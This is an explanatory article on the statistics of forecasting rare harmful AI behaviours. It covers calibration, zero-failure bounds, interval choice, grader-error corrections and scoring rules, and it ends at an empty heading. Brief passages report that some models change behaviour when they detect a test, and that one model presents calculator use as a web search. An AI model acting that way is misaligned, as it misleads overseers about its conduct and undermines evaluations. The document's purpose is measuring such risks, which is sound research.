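# Calibration of Probability Forecasts for Rare Extreme Events in AI Evaluations

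## What are calibrated forecasts and rare extreme events in AI evaluation?

A probability forecast is a probability assigned to an event before the outcome is known, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. For a quantity, such as tomorrow's highest wind speed, the forecast is a probability distribution over its possible values. Weather services publish such forecasts daily, and banks make them for losses. AI developers have begun to make them about their own models. Before a release, they may try to estimate how often the model will deceive its users, or how likely it is ever to give someone working instructions for a chemical weapon. Some of the most important outcomes almost never occur in tests, so their probabilities are hard to estimate beforehand and the estimates are hard to check afterwards.

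### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. As *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) puts it, the event should occur in about 80% of the cases with a stated probability of about 0.80. In symbols, P(event | stated probability = s) = s for every s that the forecaster uses. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so one dry day cannot refute an 80% forecast of rain. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the methods used in machine learning, therefore calls for a "sufficiently large and diverse set of forecasts" before judging calibration.

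Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on two days out of ten, both among the first five. The base rate, meaning the overall frequency of the event, is 20%. Three forecasters each issue ten forecasts.

| Forecaster | Stated for days 1–5 | Stated for days 6–10 | Rain on days 1–5 | Rain on days 6–10 | Calibrated on these days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Yes: 2 of 10 at "20%" |
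| B | 40% | 0% | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Yes: 2 of 5 at "40%", 0 of 5 at "0%" |
| C | 80% | 0% | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | No: 2 of 5 at "80%" |

Forecaster A repeats the base rate and has a perfect record. A roofer who wants to know which days to work learns nothing from A that a table of past rainfall would not have told her, while B's forecasts free the last five days. The difference is sharpness, which for yes-or-no events means how far the forecasts depart from the base rate. Meteorologists call a forecast of the long-term base rate "climatology", and *On the reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (2013) notes that a system which always issues it is perfectly reliable even though it may add no information. Forecaster C shows that sharpness is no virtue by itself, since C departs furthest from the base rate and is wrong. (Ten days suffice for the arithmetic only. Even when the true chance of rain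 is 20% every day, exactly two wet days in ten turn up just 30% of the time.)

The same problem arises for forecasts of a quantity. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated an atmosphere whose state on each occasion is a number μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts that distribution. A climatological forecaster knows only the long-run record and always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. For each forecast, they recorded the probability it had given to values at or below the outcome. If forecasts are well calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the probabilities spread evenly for both forecasters, and very nearly evenly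 for two others that were deliberately biased.

Yet the ideal and the climatological forecaster disagree widely about extremes. The climatological forecaster always gives an outcome above 3 a 1.7% chance, whereas the ideal forecaster gives it a 16% chance when μ is 2 and a 0.003% chance when μ is −1. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies the same principle to forecasts of extremes. It also checks calibration separately from proper scoring rules (scores whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability), because a forecast can score well by being sharper even if it is less well calibrated.

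A meteorologist can look up the base rate of an extreme event, but no such record exists for an unreleased AI model, and the base rate is often what the developer wants to know. A forecast that correctly gave every query the same one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer would therefore be a great help to someone deciding whether to release the model, even though it would have no sharpness and would not show which queries need safeguards.

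### Evaluation and deployment

An AI evaluation is a test in which researchers give a model a set of questions or tasks and grade what it produces. In automated evaluations, software does the grading, often another language model. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers this subset. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute.

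In deployment, when real people and programs use a released model, it receives far more queries than in any evaluation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions every day. Evaluations also tend to ask each query only once or a few times. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a query once and give a harmful answer to the same query another time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model took the most probable word at every step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at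 least one harmful answer.

Evaluations differ from deployments in content too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes three ways in which this happens:

- The test prompts may not cover a behaviour that nobody thought to look for.
- Test designers choose prompts with particular failures in mind, often ones that have occurred before.
- Models can recognise a test. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled 5.4% of real conversations as looking like an evaluation, against almost 100% for traditional test sets made up mainly of synthetic examples.

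Differences between evaluation and deployment can bias a measured failure rate in either direction. Prompts chosen because they once caused problems will make failures look more common than they are in ordinary use. Failures can also look less common than they are, because some models change their behaviour when they detect a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A behaviour the test doesn't cover gets an estimate of zero, or no estimate. A failure rate from an evaluation is therefore a forecast of the rate in deployment only if someone has given reasons why the two should agree.

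### What the forecast is about

"Risk" can refer to the rate of a behaviour per query, to the chance of at least one occurrence in a deployment, or to a single large event in society. People often treat a number for one as if it described another.

A behaviour's production rate is the share of real conversations or tasks in which a released model shows it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured production rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They found that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search, occurred about 35 times per 100,000 conversations. A production rate averages over everything users ask, whereas what Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability is the probability that one fixed query makes the model show the behaviour. This probability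 can be close to zero for nearly all queries and large for a handful.

Aggregate risk is the chance that a behaviour occurs at least once in a whole deployment. For calculator hacking this chance is practically 1, so knowing it doesn't help a developer. Aggregate risk matters when even a single failure can be catastrophic, as Jones and colleagues say of high-stakes risks. Their running example is a model that gives out instructions for making chlorine gas. A forecast of aggregate risk is much harder to check than a forecast of a rate, because a deployment of a million conversations provides a million trials of the rate but only one trial of whether the behaviour appears at all.

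A large societal event, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people, is even further removed from what an evaluation measures. A harmful answer is at most one step towards it, because someone must request the answer with intent to harm, act on it and succeed. The same harm might also come about by a route that no test query resembles. The probabilities of these other steps and routes cannot be calculated from query results. There is also no series of similar trials to count afterwards, so calibration here can only mean the track record of a forecaster or method across many different questions.

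### Rare and extreme

A rare event is a yes-or-no outcome with a very small probability per trial, such as a harmful answer that a model gives once in a million queries. An extreme event is an outcome far out in the distribution of some measured quantity, such as a loss of ten billion dollars. The categories overlap because a threshold turns a magnitude into a yes-or-no event. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, gives winds above 50 knots as an example. AI evaluations also use thresholds. In the study by Angell and colleagues, a grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers that score at least 0.75 count as harmful.

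A threshold discards the information about how far the outcome went beyond it. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, keep that information by splitting the probability in two. For a quantity Y, a high threshold t and a further distance x,

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x | Y > t).

The first factor is whether an excess occurs, and the second is how severe it is. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance to a loss above $100 million. If such a loss happens, one thinks it has a 10% chance of exceeding $1 billion, and the other thinks 50%. Their probabilities for the billion-dollar loss are then 0.1% and 0.5%. We could not determine which forecaster was right from a record of how often losses passed $100 million, so tail calibration, the form of calibration that applies to very high thresholds, has to cover both factors. Most AI evaluations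 record only whether a behaviour occurred, so they mainly support forecasts of rare events. Forecasts of harm in society also have to account for severity.

### From a rate to the chance of at least one

The rate per query and the chance of at least one occurrence are connected by a short calculation. Let p be the probability of a failure on each query and n the number of queries. The expected number of failures is np. If the queries are independent, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one failure is

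1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is one in a million and n is one million, the expected number of failures is exactly 1, but the chance of at least one failure is only about 63% because some days have several. Over many such days, about 37% have no failures, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more, which brings the average up to 1.

For small p the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so that only the product np matters.

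| Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The two columns nearly agree in the top rows, where np is a good approximation. The approximation fails further down, and beyond np = 1 it would give a probability above 100%. A footnote in the paper by Angell and colleagues uses it where it no longer holds. For a million daily queries with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, they write 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε = 1, where ε is the probability per query. The average is indeed one harmful output a day, but the probability of at least one is 0.63. The footnote only motivates the problem, and their method does not depend on the approximation because it estimates a probability for each query.

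Real queries differ in p, so the formula of Jones and colleagues gives each query its own elicitation probability and multiplies the chances of no failure. The assumption that failures are independent is more delicate than the assumption that p is the same for every query. Failures with a common cause, such as a trick that spreads among users, come in clusters, which makes the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula gives for the same average probability of failure.

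Even this simple version shows that an evaluation can miss failures that would be frequent in deployment. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in a million queries. At a billion queries a day, the same model would produce about 1,000 failures daily. To keep the chance of even one failure per day below 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in a hundred billion.

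### Why the tail is hard

Rare events provide few outcomes to learn from. OpenAI states that its simulated deployments cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that a million-sample run would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. By the formula above, the run has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one such failure. This scarcity also makes forecasts harder to check after release. Suppose one forecaster estimates a failure rate of one in a million conversations, another estimates one in two million, and a million conversations pass without a failure. The chance of that result is 37% if the higher rate is true and 61% if the lower one is, so it does little to show which forecaster is right.

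Waiting for more data is harmful when the stakes are high. Allen and colleagues observe that extreme events often have the largest impacts on the people who use forecasts. A weather service that misjudges light rain can correct its forecasts within a season, with little harm done. But when a forecast concerns a failure that could kill people, the data needed to improve it would come from the same failures it was meant to help prevent.

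Models also change before the outcomes are known. Williams and colleagues drew on four deployments in OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one new model every two months. Misbehaviour rates often changed more within a single deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation) make that comparison uncertain. Records of what happens after release may also be poor. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, describe the methods and even the vocabulary for monitoring deployed AI as nascent. A developer who sees a serious failure will normally patch the model, so the system that the forecast described is no longer in use.

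## How small a failure rate can an evaluation measure by counting?

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate is to run the model n times, count the failures and divide by n. If failures are rare, the count is usually zero, and so is the estimate, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion. Observing no failures does rule out high failure rates, and a short calculation gives an upper bound.

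### The rule of three

Suppose that each of n independent trials fails with the same probability p. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would occur less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

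p ≈ 3/n.

If an evaluation runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3%, and 100,000 give 0.003%. Because the bound is inversely proportional to the number of trials, a bound of one in a million requires three million trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced by 4.6.

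OpenAI researchers use the same equation to work out what an evaluation is likely to detect. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models write new answers in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. They state that a failure with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of this size. This matches the equation, since the expected number of failures is 3 and 1 − e^(−3) is about 95%. Such a sample therefore cannot reliably detect failures much rarer than 3 in 100,000.

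### Where the usual error bar fails

Most error bars on evaluation results come from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. If p̂ is the observed failure rate, the usual 95% interval, also called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 3 failures in 10,000 trials, this gives −0.4 to 6.4 per 10,000. A failure rate can't be negative, and cutting the interval off at zero would still leave the upper end too low. If the true rate were 7 per 10,000, about 8% of evaluations of this size would show three failures or fewer, so seeing three is only weak evidence against that rate. With no failures, p̂ and the term under the square root are both zero, so the formula gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty, even after only ten trials.

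A larger evaluation does not make the usual interval more reliable unless it also contains more failures. The interval is based on the normal curve, which is symmetric, whereas the count of a rare event is lopsided because it cannot fall below zero but can be well above its average. The table shows the interval's coverage, which is how often it contains the true rate. For a given expected number of failures, coverage is almost the same with a thousand trials as with a billion.

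| Expected failures (np) | Coverage of the usual "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 93% |

In the top row, the interval almost never contains the true failure rate, because the evaluation nearly always finds no failures, and the interval is then a single point at zero.

### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the probabilities of the counts themselves instead of the normal curve. For 3 failures in 10,000, its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 8.8 per 10,000. Its lower end is the rate at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 0.6 per 10,000. An interval built this way contains the true rate in at least 95% of evaluations, whatever that rate is. The share is usually higher than 95% because counts are whole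 numbers and the two tails rarely come out at exactly 2.5%, and this extra coverage requires a wider interval.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the evaluation, and updates it with the failure count. Jeffreys' prior has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to the data. After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), where Beta is a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The interval runs from the 2.5% point of this distribution to its 97.5% point, although by convention it starts at zero when there are no failures. The mean of the same distribution, (k + ½)/(n + 1), is a point estimate that is never zero. Williams and colleagues use this estimate in their forecasting study at OpenAI because a zero count would make the ratio of forecast to observed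 rate infinite.

The next table compares these intervals with the Wilson interval, which corrects the normal interval by calculating the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate.

| 95% interval, per 10,000 | 3 failures in 10,000 | 0 failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (Wald) | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0 to 0 |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| Wilson | 1.0 to 8.8 | 0 to 3.8 |
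| Jeffreys | 0.8 to 8.0 | 0 to 2.5 |

(The exact interval ends at 3.7 rather than 3 after a clean run because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end, where the rule of three allows 5%.)

A developer who promises that a failure rate lies below some limit should use the exact interval. The Jeffreys interval is shorter, but it can be too optimistic when an evaluation finds no failures. If the true rate were slightly above 2.5 per 10,000, about 8% of evaluations of this size would find no failures and give Jeffreys intervals wholly below the true rate, compared with the intended 2.5%. Jeffreys is more useful to a forecaster, who needs a full distribution for the rate to calculate, say, the chance of at least one failure in a deployment. It also does well when averaged over many categories of failure, where guarding against the worst case in each would make all the intervals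 too wide. With few failures, however, the bound depends heavily on the prior. After no failures, the one-sided 95% bound is 1.9/n under Jeffreys' prior and 3/n under a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. After ten failures, the two bounds differ by only 4%.

Exact intervals also show that measuring a failure rate takes more trials than detecting a failure. Sheahan and Carroll write that their sample allows estimates down to 0.001%, or one event in 100,000, which is the smallest rate above zero that the count can produce. But the exact interval for a single event runs from 0.00003% to 0.006%, a factor of about 220. Ten failures are enough to estimate the rate to within about a factor of two, and a hundred to within about 20%. For a failure that occurs once in a million trials, a developer therefore needs about three million trials to be fairly sure of seeing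 it and ten million to measure its rate even roughly. When that many trials are impractical, methods such as importance sampling can make the failure common in the sample and then adjust the estimate to correct for this.

### The case against the central limit theorem

In the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, written for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the usual error bars, based on the central limit theorem, are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Such tests are increasingly common because expert-written questions are expensive.

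Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and simulated 200 evaluations for each value at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to 95% at all four sizes. The exact interval was wider than necessary, so they recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian one.

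The coverage of 92.5%, instead of 95%, is an average over accuracies from 0 to 100%, most of which produce many successes and many failures. Coverage falls to 63% when the failure rate is 1%, because the same 100 questions then produce only one failure on average.

Bowyer and colleagues concede that the usual interval is adequate when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can easily tell beforehand whether a given number of questions is large enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to apply and no worse in large samples. Their case is stronger for rare failures than the paper's title suggests. An evaluation of 100,000 conversations has far more than "a few hundred datapoints", but it is still too small to rely on the usual interval for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. It is expected to produce only one such failure, the same number as a test of 100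 questions with a 1% failure rate.

Later simulations support the criticism but not every recommendation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* compares the same intervals for single rates, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the usual interval's coverage is consistently below 95%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for single rates in tests of up to 100 items and strongly advises against the bootstrap at that size. He disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about comparing two models on the same questions. In his simulations, the worst-case coverage of their Bayesian method for these comparisons was poorer than that of a simple adjusted interval by Bonett and Price, and the Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 items.

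The advice to use Wilson intervals needs a qualification when failures are very rare. If the expected number of failures is just under 0.18, about 16% of evaluations will show at least one, and the Wilson interval will then lie above the true rate, so its coverage is only 84%. Overstating the risk in this way is less dangerous than understating it, as the Jeffreys interval does after a run with no failures, but a forecaster who wants an accurate number should avoid both errors.

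### When the grader is wrong

All these intervals assume that each recorded failure is real, but automated graders make mistakes. Suppose 100,000 answers include 10 harmful ones, and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. It will flag about 100 good answers and at most 10 harmful ones, so the measured rate can be eleven times the true one. The exact interval around 110 flags runs from 90 to 133 per 100,000, well above the true rate of 10, and a larger evaluation would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

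Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It uses the grader's sensitivity q₁, the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity q₀, the share of good answers that it passes. If θ is the true failure rate, the share f of answers that the grader flags is

f = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (f + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, f is 0.11% and q₀ is 99.9%. If the grader catches every harmful answer, q₁ is 100% and the formula gives the true rate of 10 per 100,000.

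The correction requires the grader's specificity, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose people check 10,000 good answers and find that the grader flagged 10 of them. The exact interval for its false-flag rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected failure rate is 62 per 100,000 at the lower figure and −74 per 100,000 at the higher one. The correction subtracts one small number from another that is almost equal to it, so a slight error in either can exceed the difference.

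Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model graders and give its approximate variance. With failures as the event of interest, m₀ good answers and m₁ failures that people have labelled, it is

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

When θ is tiny, the last term in the brackets is almost zero, so uncertainty about the sensitivity hardly matters. The middle term, which reflects uncertainty about the specificity, stays nearly the same size. In the example, it is nine times the first term, and the standard error is 33 per 100,000, more than three times the rate itself. Even with a million labelled good answers, the standard error would be about 11 per 100,000, because the number of false flags also varies by chance between evaluations.

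This problem has occurred in published corrections. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue fell below zero; the specificity used there was estimated from three labelled items. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the grader wrongly flagged 3 of 94 labelled negatives (3.2%), and the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the flagged share was below that rate. Such a zero means only that the grader flagged no more items than its own errors would explain.

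A common check on graders does not reveal this problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, the denominator of the correction, because the variance grows as 1/J² when the grader is poor. The grader in the example has a J of 0.999, close to the maximum of 1, yet the correction is still useless at a rate of 10 per 100,000. Fiedler finds that prediction-powered inference holds up better with poor graders. This alternative adjusts the grader's average using a human-labelled sample of the same model's answers. But the sample would still have too few failures, because at this rate 1,000 randomly chosen answers would contain an average of 0.1 harmful ones.

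For rare failures, having people read every flagged answer is often more practical. Reading 110 answers takes about a day and removes the false flags if the readers judge correctly. The count still leaves out harmful answers that the grader missed, so it is only a lower bound on the number of harmful answers in the sample.

### Near-duplicate prompts

The rule of three and the intervals above also assume independent trials. Evaluation prompts are often variants of one another, such as one harmful request in fifty wordings. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others, so the fiftieth refusal adds much less information than the first.

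Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If the prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision, is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

When ρ is 0, every prompt counts in full. When ρ is 1, each group counts as a single prompt.

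Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants with different names and numbers. The score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent stayed about equally wide, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the formula implies that the 100 problems from ten templates give as much information as about 13 independent ones. The loss of information is much smaller when the tasks in a group differ more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, 40 tasks from two software projects gave as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random.

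Repeated runs of the same prompt have a similar effect. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) compares Wilson intervals with intervals from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of trials instead of single ones. The cluster intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide, which implies that the trials carried about as much information as a seventeenth as many independent trials.

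The cluster bootstrap does not work when an evaluation records no failures, because resampling groups of zeros yields only zeros. For the same reason, we cannot use such an evaluation to estimate how strongly failures would cluster. Qiu instead takes ρ from earlier results on similar questions, but his values describe ordinary successes and failures at mathematics and programming, and rare harmful answers may cluster more or less strongly.

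A cautious developer can instead apply the rule of three to the number of groups. If 10,000 prompts from 100 templates produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% if the prompts are independent, but 3% if the variants of a template always succeed or fail together. Grouping also matters in the study by Angell and colleagues, who sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, or 3.1 million answers in total. With 10,000 answers per request, researchers can show that a particular request fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. But the sample size is only 313 for estimating the share of all harmful requests that the model would ever answer.

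## How should a forecast of a very small probability be scored?

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number used to rank forecasters or methods. For rare events, the score has to distinguish between probabilities that are all close to zero but differ by factors of ten or a hundred. The two standard scores treat these gaps very differently.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

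Let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the average over all forecasts of −ln p when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it does not, measured in nats. Lower is better for both.

Both scores are proper. If the true probability is q, stating p instead of q raises the expected penalty by

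- (p − q)² under the Brier score, and
- q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) under the log score.

Each expression is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100,000, the extra penalty per trial is about 0.000001 under the Brier score and about 0.0036 nats under the log score. The table gives the total penalties over 1,000 trials.

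| Events in 1,000 trials | Chance | Brier: "1 in 1,000" | Brier: "1 in 100,000" | Log: "1 in 1,000" | Log: "1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.0010 | 0.0000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.9990 | 1.0000 | 7.91 | 11.52 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.9970 | 2.0000 | 14.81 | 23.04 |

After one event, the log scores differ by 3.6 nats, so the outcomes were about 37 times as probable under the true forecast as under the low one. The Brier scores differ by one part in a thousand, and rounding would hide the difference in most published tables.

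The log score produces this result from the same information the Brier score uses. When each forecaster repeats a single number, the outcomes affect both scores only through the number of events, as Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. In the table, both scores favour the true forecast after one event and the low forecast after none. The size of the gap starts to matter when scores for rare and ordinary events are averaged together. Suppose the two forecasters also give probabilities of 50% and 52% for one ordinary event, which then happens. Their Brier penalties for this event differ by 0.02, about twenty times the gap from the thousand rare trials, while their log penalties differ by 0.04, about a ninetieth of the corresponding gap.

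Even the log score needs many trials when the forecasts are closer together. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.001 and 0.00033 over 10,000 trials. They took 0.001 as the true probability because it resembles seismologists' estimate for a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck. They counted a ranking as settled only if an exact confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. The Brier score settled the ranking in favour of the correct forecast 21% of the time, and the log score did so 30% of the time. The log score does slightly better because it can settle the ranking with 12 events, while the Brier score needs 13.

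### Forecasts of zero

The Brier score has a more serious fault in the tail, where it can rank a forecast of zero above one that recognises the risk. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) considers an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says it is impossible, and another who says 1 in 400. Compared with forecasting the true probability, the first forecast adds 0.000001 to the expected penalty and the second adds 0.00000225, so the forecast of zero scores better on average. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the Brier score penalises over- and underestimates of the same absolute size equally. An underestimate can't be off by more than the true probability, so a forecast of zero is penalised no more than a forecast of twice the true probability, and less than any higher forecast.

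Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Serafini and colleagues accept it where overconfidence does little harm, but suggest the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. Evaluations of catastrophic failures are much more like alarm systems.

Under the log score, a forecaster who states zero for an event that then happens receives a penalty of −ln 0, which is infinite, and no number of good forecasts can bring the average back down. Jewson thinks this is right because nobody can be completely certain, but in practice people do state zero. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) ranks human forecasters by Brier score and notes that a log score would require adjusting their forecasts of 0 and 1, which were "not uncommon in the data". The size of the adjustment determines the penalty. If the event happens, the penalty is 9.2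 nats when zero has been replaced with 1 in 10,000, and 20.7 nats when it has been replaced with 1 in a billion.

A less arbitrary solution for evaluations is to avoid forecasts of zero. With Jeffreys' prior, an evaluation of 10,000 trials without a failure gives an estimate of 1 in 20,000. If a failure later occurs, the logarithmic penalty is 9.9 nats, which follows from the size of the evaluation.

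An improper score can do more damage than either of these. Earthquake researchers have used a "parimutuel gambling score", in which forecasters stake their probabilities against each other and share the winnings. Serafini and colleagues prove that it is improper with three or more forecasters, and also when forecasts are ranked by their winnings against a fixed reference forecast. When the reference was 0.005 and the true probability was 0.001, a forecast three times too low ranked highest in 33% of simulated experiments, and the true probability almost never did. Most bins contain no earthquake, so a forecaster who gives a lower probability than an inflated reference usually wins.

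### Scoring a count

Forecasts of production rates concern many conversations at once. If a forecaster states a rate p and K failures then occur in N conversations, adding up the log penalties gives

−K ln p − (N − K) ln(1 − p).

This is the binomial negative log-likelihood, up to a constant that is the same for every forecaster. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count. Williams and colleagues chose this score for their main comparisons of forecasting methods before seeing the outcomes, and averaged it over categories of misbehaviour.

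The average gives common categories far more weight than rare ones. If a forecast is ten times too low, the extra penalty compared with a perfect forecast is 140 nats when 100 failures occur in 100,000 conversations, but only 1.4 nats when one occurs. This weighting is sensible as a measure of evidence, since 100 failures provide much more information about a rate than one does. However, a method could have the best average and still be badly wrong about the rarest behaviours.

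Williams and colleagues describe individual categories using the multiplicative error, which is 10 in both cases. It is easier to read but not proper. If a forecaster knows that a behaviour will occur 0.1 times on average in the sample, the observed count will be zero about 90% of the time, and Jeffreys smoothing turns that zero into half a failure. The forecaster would therefore get the lowest expected error by forecasting half a failure, five times the true rate. Williams and colleagues avoid rewarding such forecasts by leaving the multiplicative error out of their formal tests.

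### Why calibration error misses the tail

Many studies of forecasting by language models also report the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the forecasts by stated probability into bins, usually ten of equal width. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share of events that happened against the average stated probability for each bin.

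*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses both on 1,367 events from a prediction market. The lowest bin in its reliability diagrams runs from 0 to 10%, so forecasts of 1% and 0.001% share it. If every forecast in that bin is 1% and the true rate is 0.001%, the gap is less than 0.01, even though the forecasts are a thousand times too high. The five models the paper highlights have calibration errors between 0.041 and 0.067, so a gap below 0.01 in the tail would hardly show.

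Errors within a bin can also cancel. Suppose half the events in a bin have a true probability of 1% and the other half 0.001%, and a forecaster swaps the two. The average forecast and the expected frequency are both 0.5005%, so the reliability diagram looks perfect. However, the forecaster's expected log score is 0.035 nats per forecast worse than it would be with the correct probabilities. The same weakness appears outside the tail. Yang and colleagues report that Llama-4-Scout had a lower calibration error than the market's own prices (0.060 against 0.069) but a clearly worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187).

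Narrower bins, such as one for each power of ten, would keep 1% apart from 0.001%, but each bin would need enough outcomes. Suppose we want to detect a forecaster whose events happen twice as often as stated, while wrongly flagging a calibrated forecaster at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 independent forecasts of "1 in 1,000", we would need to see at least four events before flagging a forecaster, and we would detect the overconfident one only 14% of the time. With 10,000 forecasts, the threshold is 16 events and the chance of detection rises to 84%. Checking a claim of one in a million to the same standard takes ten million forecasts.

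### Scoring against a known rate

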